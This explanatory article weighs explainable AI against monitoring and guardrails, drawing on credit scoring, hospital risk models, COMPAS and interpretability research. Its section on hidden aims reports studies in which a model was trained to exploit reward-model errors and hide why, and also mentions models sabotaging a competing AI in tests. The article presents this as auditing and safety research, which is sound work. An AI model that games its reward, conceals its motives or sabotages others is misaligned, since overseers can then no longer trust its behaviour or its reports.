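# Does explaining an AI system's decisions make it safer? Explanation compared with monitoring and guardrails

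## What explanation, monitoring and guardrails are

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into ways of telling people why an AI system produced a particular output. Banks use AI systems to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to support diagnosis, and millions of people use chatbots that run on language models. Many of these systems contain models that even their developers don't understand in detail. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about how much this matters for safety. Some hold that people can't oversee a system without knowing the reasons for its outputs. Others expect to gain more safety from watching what a system does, blocking some of its outputs and limiting what it may do.

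People on both sides often treat three questions as one: why the model produced an output, whether the output is acceptable, and what stops an unacceptable output from doing harm.

An explanation tells a person why a model produced a particular output. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) adds that an observer should be able to tell from it how far a given input determined or influenced the output. A justification shows that an output is acceptable under a norm, such as a law, a medical standard or fairness. It need not describe how anyone reached the decision, as Miller (2017) points out in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. For example, when a self-driving car stops for a pedestrian, its maker can defend the stop as lawful and safe without describing how the car's software turned its input into that decision (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023, *Bridging the Transparency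 Gap*). Courts already work this way. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects a record of firing neurons, as Górski (2026) observes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) uses "justification" more broadly, for the decision to use a model at all. Much of the evidence for that decision is the model's track record. Developers test the model on new cases and count its errors, which they can do without knowing how it works inside. The results are a good guide only while real cases resemble the test cases, which is one reason to keep monitoring the model once it is in use.

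Monitoring means observing a system in use (its inputs, outputs, actions, internal states or outcomes) so that someone or something can step in. A guardrail is a mechanism outside or around the model that blocks, changes or holds back an input, output or action. A guardrail intervenes by itself, whereas a monitor that only produces reports prevents nothing until somebody acts on them.

"Safer" here means fewer or less severe harms from the system in use. This is close to the ordinary definition of risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The harms include a wrongly refused loan and a chatbot answer that helps someone commit a crime. This meaning of "safer" leaves out some good reasons for explaining decisions. A person who learns why a bank refused her a loan may be better able to plan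 her life, and she may be owed an explanation, even if the number of wrong refusals doesn't change.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict the probability that a loan applicant will default, meaning fail to repay. The average prediction is 0.12. The model predicts 0.30 for one applicant, and the bank refuses her the loan.

Four parties have a stake in the system: the developer, who built the model; the operator, the organisation that runs the system, which here is the bank; the user, the loan officer who reads the score and acts on it; and the affected person, the applicant. EU law calls the operator the "deployer". According to *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2025), the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems, including credit scoring, to assign competent people to oversee the system, to keep its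 logs and to suspend its use when they identify a risk.

When the applicant asks why, one common kind of answer is a feature attribution, an explanation that assigns each input a share of the output. Here the shares add up to 0.18, the difference between her prediction and the average.

| | Default risk |
|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.12 |
| Missed payments | +0.11 |
| Short employment | +0.05 |
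| Postcode | +0.04 |
| Savings | −0.02 |
| This applicant's prediction | 0.30 |

SHAP, the attribution method that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, requires the shares and the average prediction to add up exactly to the applicant's prediction. The equation is f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M, where f(x) is the prediction for this applicant, φ₀ is the average prediction and each remaining φ is the share of one of the M inputs. SHAP computes each share by averaging how much the input changes the expected prediction over every order in which the inputs could be added. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) treats attributions as comparisons with a chosen reference, so the applicant would generally see different figures if the bank compared her with people it had only just approved.

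The table shows her that missed payments account for most of the gap, that her savings helped a little, and that her postcode added 0.04. Górski notes that data that look neutral can stand in for race or gender, and the EU's Consumer Credit Directive limits lenders to relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Whether a postcode counts as such information is a legal question that attribution can't settle. Even a postcode share of zero would not have shown that the refusal was right, because the missed payments might belong to somebody else with the same name.

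Now suppose the bank monitors the same system. Each month its staff record what share of applicants in each group the model leads them to refuse, and which borrowers later default. If the model predicted a 10 per cent default rate for approved borrowers in one district but only 5 per cent defaulted, while its predictions elsewhere were about right, the bank has good evidence that the model overstates risk in that district. It can then correct the model or stop using it there without examining any attributions. An outcome audit is this kind of comparison between a system's outputs and what later happened to the people concerned. It has two weaknesses. Defaults take months or years to appear, long after this applicant has received her letter. The bank also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, because it did not lend to them.

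A guardrail could have caught her case before the letter went out. The bank might set a rule that any refusal of a loan above 20,000 euros goes to a member of staff, who makes a new decision. The rule needs only the amount and the model's result. It doesn't cover someone who asked for 5,000 euros, and its value depends on what the reviewer does next. Bengio and colleagues consider human involvement important in areas such as finance, where wrong decisions can do significant harm, but they also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems more than they deserve. The result is over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. A reviewer who wants to avoid it may well ask to see the attribution, so the same review can involve both a guardrail and an explanation.

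### Kinds of explanation and who receives them

An attribution is only one of the things people mean by an explanation. Six kinds recur, and they tend to reach different people.

| Kind | What the recipient gets | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|
| A model simple enough to read | The formula or rules themselves | Developer; specialists at the operator |
| Feature attribution | A share of the output for each input | Developer; sometimes the user |
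| Counterfactual | A change in the inputs that would have altered the output | Affected person |
| Similar past cases | Earlier cases that resemble this one, with their outcomes | User |
| Stated reasoning | Text that a language model writes before its answer or action | User; developer and operator |
| Account of internals | A description of what happened inside the model | Developer |

Whether a model is simple enough to read depends on the reader. Górski's example is logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A statistician can follow that on paper, but a list of weights would mean nothing to most loan applicants, as Gyevnar and colleagues remark of a similar model. According to Górski, banks often limit themselves to models of this kind, and their staff use the readability mainly to improve the model.

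For more complex models, developers produce explanations afterwards with separate tools such as SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. Such explanations are local, meaning that they concern one output. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general, and the two can differ. For example, income might carry half the weight across all applicants while credit history decided one particular refusal. The difference has legal consequences. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required the disclosure of aggregate weights only, from which a refused applicant would learn how the model treats people in general but not why it refused her.

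Counterfactuals suit affected persons better because understanding them requires no statistics. Huang and Grote give the example of a loan that the lender would have approved had the applicant's income been $5,000 higher. A program typically finds a counterfactual by searching for the smallest change to the input that changes the output. The applicant cannot work one out from her attribution, because the +0.05 for short employment is a share of the gap between her predicted risk and the average. It does not measure how far her predicted risk would fall after another year in the job.

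Huang and Grote distinguish two purposes that counterfactuals can serve, recourse and contestability. Recourse means being able to change a future decision, for example by earning more and applying again. Contestability means having enough information to demand that the bank revoke a decision it has already made. They doubt that counterfactuals serve contestability well, and the loan case supports their doubt. If the missed payments on the applicant's file belong to someone else, telling her that a higher income would have helped gives her no hint of the mistake.

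Some explanations compare a decision with similar past cases. A radiologist who sees a model's reading of a scan beside earlier scans with confirmed diagnoses can judge whether the scans are really alike. Such comparisons also let people object that two people in much the same position got different answers. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* says an explanation should be able to give the reason for such a difference.

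A language model often supplies its own explanation in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer or action. This text is in plain words and requires no extra tools, but a model can write a plausible account that does not match what it computed. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the output. Attributions can be unfaithful too. The problem hardly arises for a model simple enough to read, because such a model is its own best explanation, as Lundberg and Lee put it.

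Explanations of a model's internals come from interpretability research. The word "interpretability" also refers to how well people can understand a model. Researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and try to identify what they represent. They can also use activations without explaining anything. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that developers train on activations to detect one property, such as signs of deception. When a probe raises an alarm, the operator learns that something may be wrong, but not necessarily why. Interpretability research can therefore support monitoring directly, so not all of it counts as explanation.

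Different people need different kinds of explanation. In credit scoring, Newman's *Explainability won't save AI*, published by Brookings, contrasts a developer who studies dashboards of a model's performance under different hypothetical conditions with a person who may simply want to know that a late payment lowered her score. An explanation suited to one audience can confuse another. Górski describes research in which lawyers received passages of text with the words most relevant to the model's classification marked. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and were unsure what to make of the marked words.

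### Where the dispute came from

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) traces the distinction between explaining and justifying a machine's advice to expert systems, which were programs that applied hand-written rules, and in particular to William Swartout's XPLAIN of 1983. It also describes an early worry that a justification such as "the best physicians in the country contributed to this system" may win people's trust without telling them anything about the system's limits.

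The modern field of explainable AI took shape in the mid-2010s, when complex machine-learning models were spreading into credit scoring, medical diagnosis and crime prediction. Newman recounts that DARPA, the US military's research agency, has made explainable AI a major focus since 2016. In the same period, the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, and lawyers began to argue over whether that right implies a right to an explanation. Most of the models at issue took a fixed list of inputs and returned a score or a category, so it made sense to ask how much each input contributed to the result. A loan officer or a doctor often decided what to do with that result.

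Language models suit this arrangement poorly. They take in any text and can return pages of it, and a reader learns rather little from seeing how much credit each word of a long prompt receives. Often there is no human reviewer either, and Bengio and colleagues note that human review is impractical for chat applications with millions of users. Companies turned instead to filters, which are guardrails that use a classifier to decide whether a text may pass, and to monitors that scan conversations, chains of thought or activations. For agents, which can browse the web, edit files and take other actions with little human oversight, operators also restrict what the system can access. These developments led researchers to measure a new property, monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect a behaviour from what the model writes and does.

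Filters and monitors are now in wide use, while interpretability techniques had seen little use in production systems when Bengio and colleagues published their review in February 2026. NIST, the US standards institute, calls monitoring after deployment crucial but describes the field as fragmented. The demand for explanations is older than language models, and the institutions where it began now apply it to them too. *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, counts language models among the systems that financial firms find hard to explain, and treats explainability as essential to accountability, regulatory compliance and consumer trust.

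## The case that explaining decisions makes AI systems safer

Some people who expect explanations to make AI systems safer study software that scores patients, borrowers or defendants from a table of facts, while others worry about the most capable language models. They agree that developers and operators who understand a model can find dangers in it before anyone is harmed. Many people also make a separate claim, that a person affected by a decision needs to know the reasons for it in order to contest it.

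### Failures that nobody thought to test for

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) starts from the limits of testing. An engineer can measure how often a model is right, but she can't list every situation in which a semi-autonomous car has to behave safely, or every hidden correlation that might make a credit model discriminate. The model's goal may also leave something out. A clinical system might choose the treatment that lowers cholesterol most, without regard to whether patients will keep taking it. The paper calls such gaps incompleteness and distinguishes them from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate the likely error in an instrument's reading of a missile's position, but not the effect of a danger that nobody has written down. If they can see the model's reasons, they can at least judge whether those reasons are sound.

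A hospital project from the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe, shows what tests can miss. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. They trained several kinds of model on the records of past patients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

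The researchers also trained a system that produced written rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules, and one of them was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described the records correctly. Hospitals had usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept them alive.

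An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients came from the same records. The asthma patients among them had received the same intensive care, so a model that scored them as low risk was correct.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to remove it, such as deleting asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind the networks contained. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead, a less accurate model that they could check.

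Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a more accurate kind of readable model. It has this form:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve that gives the contribution of one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ gives the joint contribution of a pair of features. Adding one to the sum multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. A doctor can look at every curve as a graph and every pair as a heat map. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and a doctor could correct it by setting it to zero or redrawing it. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the researchers of the 1990s had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, do better because they get earlier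 and more intensive care.

Whether the asthma term needs correcting depends on who uses the model. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get, which the records show. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care, and the records don't contain that information.

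A sceptic can reply that the readable model only displayed a correlation, and it took people who knew medicine to recognise it as absurd. They might have missed a harmful pattern that looked plausible. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their model's small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86 reflect retirement, a change in how doctors treat the very old, or chance. Someone could also have found the asthma pattern without reading the network, by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predictions. Repeating this for all 46 features would be practical, but a person who did so without suspecting any particular feature would be explaining the model by other means. The work also grows quickly if pairs of features matter, since 46 features form 1,035 pairs.

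Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that some systems need no explanation, such as ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. In these cases, either mistakes do little harm or people have studied and validated the system enough in real use to trust it. But a hospital could have gained that experience with the pneumonia networks only by sending asthma patients home.

### Models that people can read directly

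Rudin (2018) goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that organisations should not use an opaque model for decisions about someone's health or liberty and then attach an explanation to it. If a surrogate model, such as the one LIME fits, agrees with the opaque model 90 per cent of the time, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and nobody knows which cases those are. A readable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation.

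Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. She compares it with a model that the program CORELS produced from data from Broward County, Florida. That model has only three conditions for predicting an arrest within two years: the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On the Broward County data, the two had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions.

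Readability matters for safety here in two ways. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all 130-item forms will contain an error, and Rudin reports that such errors have sometimes decided bail. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to take that into account themselves, and some may not know this. With the short list of rules, a judge can see at once what is missing.

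CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

The constant λ determines how heavily the program penalizes complexity. At λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Searches like this can take enormous computing time, and readable models also require expert work. Rudin acknowledges both drawbacks but thinks the effort is justified when the decisions are important. She suggests a possible mandate that would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes uses wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers of opaque models to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

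All of this depends on Rudin's claim that readable models need not be less accurate, particularly for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning. The COMPAS comparison supports this claim less than it first appears to, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, without machine learning, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. The hospital models are a better test, since Caruana and colleagues compared their readable model with strong opaque ones on the same patients.

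| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests (opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Readable curves and pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Later comparisons support Rudin's view for the best readable models but contradict it for the simplest ones. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) ranks six models on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine, a descendant of the readable hospital model, came first with an average rank of 2.75, just ahead of the opaque LightGBM at 2.80. On the 24 datasets that were real rather than synthetic, LightGBM led by 0.9094 to 0.9080 in AUC, a gap that would rarely matter in practice. Plain linear models fare much worse. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark with chess-style ratings, gives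 the best of them 919 points and the leading neural network 1569. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the network would do better in about 98 of 100 comparisons.

Rudin would object that benchmarks keep the data fixed. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, she found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, while her team gained far more by reading the results, correcting the data and trying again. In a small example from the pneumonia model, an oddly shaped heart-rate curve led Caruana and colleagues to discover that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, because hospital staff had entered normal values as zero.

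Other evidence shows the limits of this claim. Readable models that add up separate contributions lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many features acting together, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), and deep networks are generally more accurate when data are plentiful. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which readable models had a limited loss of accuracy. It also reviews public policy research that found no direct trade-off, but also found that readable models were not inherently more explainable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that the models with the fewest rules take significantly longer to train.

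The harder objection is that readable models that match the accuracy of opaque ones are seldom short. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a doctor could study in an afternoon, but the readmission model has more than 4,000. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms for each patient by their effect. This makes single predictions easy to follow, but nobody is likely to inspect the entire model for a mistake like the one about asthma. So a hospital that insists on a readable model may give up very little accuracy and still fail to catch such mistakes.

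### Looking for hidden aims

Rudin's remedy is of little use for language models, which consist of billions of numbers that no one chose individually. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues for inspecting such models. He writes that developers set the conditions for training but don't design the mechanisms that emerge inside the model, so training could produce a model that deceives people or seeks power. Developers can look for this by testing how the model behaves, but a deceptive model would also behave well in tests. Amodei compares relying on such tests to asking someone whether he is a terrorist.

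Amodei wants a kind of brain scan that would show most of a model's problems, including tendencies to deceive. Anthropic aims to use interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, but Amodei estimated that the field would need five to ten years to produce a dependable scan, and he worried that powerful systems would arrive first.

Anthropic tried out the idea by hiding an aim in a model and asking researchers to find it. The aim involved reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in imitation of human judges. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that these errors were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which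 suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it never to admit why it exploited the errors.

Four teams who knew nothing of this then investigated the model, with different levels of access to it and to its training data. They received one example of the model's odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the only team without access to the training data failed.

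One researcher on the best-performing team found the crucial training data in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many components called features, which each tend to respond to a recognisable concept. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which features became active, and found one that responded to text about errors in reward models. From there the team traced the documents that had taught the model its 52 errors.

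The interpretability tools may not have been necessary for this success. Anthropic's researchers later typed the same sentence into an ordinary search tool that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and it found the documents that revealed the secret just as well. The successful teams all had the training data, which contained a small set of these documents. A real model's data might contain none. With only four teams and several differences in access between them, the result can't separate the effect of the interpretability tools from the effect of the data. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that the work doesn't show whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

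The sparse autoencoder did, however, help explain one behavior that searching the training data could not. When the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe, a search for similar training text returned only recipes. The sparse autoencoder showed that features related to reward-model errors were active while the model wrote the recipe. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

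A later version of the game removed the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor found the hidden aim in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it could use a new tool that describes activations in words, and in less than 3 per cent without it, even with other interpretability tools. This is better evidence because the comparison holds access to data constant. But even with the new tool, the auditor failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts, against a model in which Anthropic had deliberately planted a single aim.

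### Repairing the cause

A filter stops harmful outputs one at a time without changing the model. Amodei points out that people can trick a model in a huge number of ways and that developers learn of each trick only when someone finds it. If developers could see what the tricks have in common inside the model, they might be able to block them all. The pneumonia model is a small-scale example, because one change to its asthma term corrects the prediction for every asthma patient.

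The right fix for a fault can also depend on its cause. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a calculator tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that figure, and a second method supported this reading. Someone who saw only the output might instead suspect that the model meant to deceive, and a developer would respond differently to that than to a model that ignores its tools.

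Early versions of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the activations in five such conversations. In one, descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". The descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was not really English. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They searched the training data and found such examples.

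A filter could have caught the Russian answers, but it would not have led anyone to the faulty examples, which a developer can delete or correct. To fix the model, the developer still has to retrain it without those examples and check that it stays in English. It is also unclear how much the activations helped, because an engineer who saw the model answering English questions in Russian might well think to look for the same mismatch in the training data.

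In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested that doubt experimentally. They collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use of language models, such as a coding mistake that a misleading name seemed to cause. They then edited the prompts, ran each version 30 times and recorded whether the behaviour changed. They asked AI agents to predict these results. Some agents saw only the original conversation, and others could also use one of three tools for reading activations, including a sparse autoencoder and the tool that had traced the language switching. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually described both the prompt and the behaviour, which the agents could already see, but almost never included a claim that one caused the other.

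Most of the behaviours in that experiment were simple, and a hidden aim may leave clearer traces in a model's activations than a coding mistake does. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools are worth having because they provide evidence about internal states that no other method does. But they advise treating any causal claim based on the tools as "suggestive evidence" until there are better results. The language case meets a higher standard because the researchers later found the faulty data.

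Developers can also look for the causes of harmful behaviour without examining a model's activations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* investigated why models took harmful actions in tests, such as sabotaging a competing AI. The researchers repeated part of the training on a smaller model, found that this reduced the behaviour only slightly, and then improved the training data. The argument for repairing causes is therefore stronger than the argument for relying on interpretability to find them.

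### Explanation alongside other safeguards

Few people who make these arguments think explanation is enough by itself. Doshi-Velez and Kim call it one of several ways to expose what a specification has left out. Rudin's proposed mandate relies on accuracy tests, because showing that a readable model performs as well as an opaque one requires measuring both. Amodei expects developers to combine his proposed "brain scan" of AI models with the techniques that train and align them, much as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and then scans again. Anthropic says its tool for describing activations can invent details and costs too much to run on every word of a long conversation or to use for large-scale monitoring during training.

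## The argument that an explanation does not make a harmful output acceptable

Once doctors had read the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, they knew why asthma patients got low scores. They still had to decide whether a hospital should act on those scores, and for that they drew on what they knew about asthma and intensive care. Critics of explainable AI build an argument on this difference:

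1. An explanation tells a person what produced an output.
2. Whether the output is acceptable depends on its effects and on the norms that apply to it, such as laws, medical standards and fairness.
3. So an explanation can be true and complete and still leave open whether the output is acceptable.

### Why an accurate attribution does not settle the loan case

The refused applicant's attribution gave her postcode a share of 0.04. Suppose that figure is accurate, and that one country forbids lenders to use addresses while another allows it. The same refusal is then unlawful in the first country and lawful in the second. The explanation is identical in both, so it can't account for the difference.

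More detail would not help. If the bank added that earlier borrowers in her district defaulted more often because a factory had closed, she would know where the 0.04 came from, but not whether it is fair to count her neighbours' defaults against her. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that an address often makes race easy to predict, so her postcode may also stand in for her race. The attribution would not show this, because it has a line for postcode but none for race.

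Some norms concern the reasons for a decision. If a law forbids a bank to refuse someone because of her sex, an accurate explanation may be the best evidence that the bank broke it. Even then, the explanation only shows why the bank refused her, and the law makes refusing her for that reason an offence. The argument therefore shows that an explanation can't settle whether an output is acceptable without a norm, though it can still be relevant.

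People may also disagree about the norm. COMPAS, the risk score that US courts use, set off a dispute of this kind. The news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial discrimination because it violated a standard called equalised odds. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the score satisfied a different standard, calibration. Loftus and colleagues define the two as follows, where A is a person's group, Ŷ is the prediction and Y is what actually happens:

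Equalised odds: P(Ŷ = y | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′, Y = y)

Calibration: P(Y = y | A = a, Ŷ = y) = P(Y = y | A = a′, Ŷ = y)

A model satisfies equalised odds if, among people with the same actual outcome, it is right equally often in each group. It is calibrated if, among people given the same prediction, that prediction comes true equally often in each group. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

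| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk prediction, later arrested | 36 | 12 |
| High-risk prediction, not arrested | 24 | 8 |
| Low-risk prediction, later arrested | 4 | 8 |
| Low-risk prediction, not arrested | 36 | 72 |

In both groups, police later arrest 60 per cent of the people with a high-risk prediction and 10 per cent of those with a low-risk one, so the score is calibrated. But among people who are never arrested, 40 per cent in Group 1 (24 of 60) had a high-risk prediction, compared with 10 per cent in Group 2 (8 of 80). A score can meet both standards, calibration and equal rates of false high-risk predictions, only in special cases, such as perfect prediction or groups with equal arrest rates. A court that understood every step of the score's calculation would still have to choose between the two standards.

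An organisation can also make an unfair model look fair by choosing which true explanation to give. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that tells a woman that a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller loan would have led to approval, but does not tell her that she would also have been approved if she were a man.

### An accurate algorithm that overlooked sick patients

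US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest.

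The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical costs in the next. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. Predicting costs was normal in the industry, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they did it. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment in its programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

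The researchers had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They linked the scores to what each patient went on to cost, and also to diagnoses, laboratory tests and vital signs, which showed how ill each patient was. Then they checked whether Black and White patients with the same score had the same average outcome:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Here R is the score and Y is the outcome. The answer depended on whether Y was cost or health.

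| Outcome for patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Annual cost in the top 5 per cent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. This is because less money is spent on their care, on average $1,801 less a year than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors' own biases. Whatever the causes, an accurate forecast of costs will underestimate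 how much care Black patients need.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Human review corrected little of this. Doctors had information from patients' records when they considered enrolment. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. That share would have been 18.3 per cent if patients had been picked at random from each band of scores, and 26.9 per cent if those with the worst predicted health had been picked from the same bands.

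An explanation of a single score would probably not have revealed the problem. An accurate attribution might have listed a patient's past costs and diagnoses, but it would not have listed race, which was not an input. The comparison with health outcomes exposed the harm, but only because the researchers had decided that a programme for sick people should select by sickness. An outcome audit that used cost as its measure would have cleared the algorithm, so audits depend on norms as much as explanations do.

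Knowing how the algorithm worked did help repair it. Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers who can't see an algorithm's training data or objective can document a disparity but can only guess at its cause. Because they knew this one predicted costs, they could train new models in the same way to predict other things. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group under the new model that predicted costs, and 26.7 per cent under the one that predicted chronic conditions.

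The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Training the model to predict a combination of health and cost reduced this excess to 7,758, a fall of 84 per cent. The repair depended on knowing what the developers had chosen to predict, and an attribution for one patient leaves that choice unexamined.

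*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a case in which an attribution could mislead in the opposite direction. Medical records understated Black participants' family histories, and an algorithm that ignored race predicted too little risk for them. A version that used race was better calibrated. Black participants made up 74.4 per cent of the people it placed in the top half of predicted risk, compared with 66.1 per cent for the version without race. Someone who read only the attributions might well have rejected the version that used race, even though it served Black participants better.

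### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Perhaps a good output is acceptable even without an explanation. That claim needs its own support, because even if an explanation can't make a harmful output acceptable, one could still be necessary for any output to be acceptable.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients accept these drugs because experience and trials show that they help.

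Plausible explanations have led to harmful treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, believing that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. But in one trial of people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died more often than the control group, so researchers ended the trial early.

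On this view, regulators should treat a diagnostic model much like a drug. They would approve it for particular tasks, require trials comparing it with existing care and recheck its accuracy as conditions change. A hospital that chose a less accurate model because people could understand how it worked would miss some diagnoses, harming patients for an undemonstrated benefit.

*Beyond Explainability* (Hackstadt, 2026), a student essay from Santa Clara University's ethics centre, also puts validation first, followed by readable models. It describes a case in which IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended a drug for a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. The drug was meant only for cancers that had, but Watson cited a study showing that it worked. Even if the study was sound, the advice could still be wrong for this patient, and a citation may well make a doctor more inclined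 to trust it.

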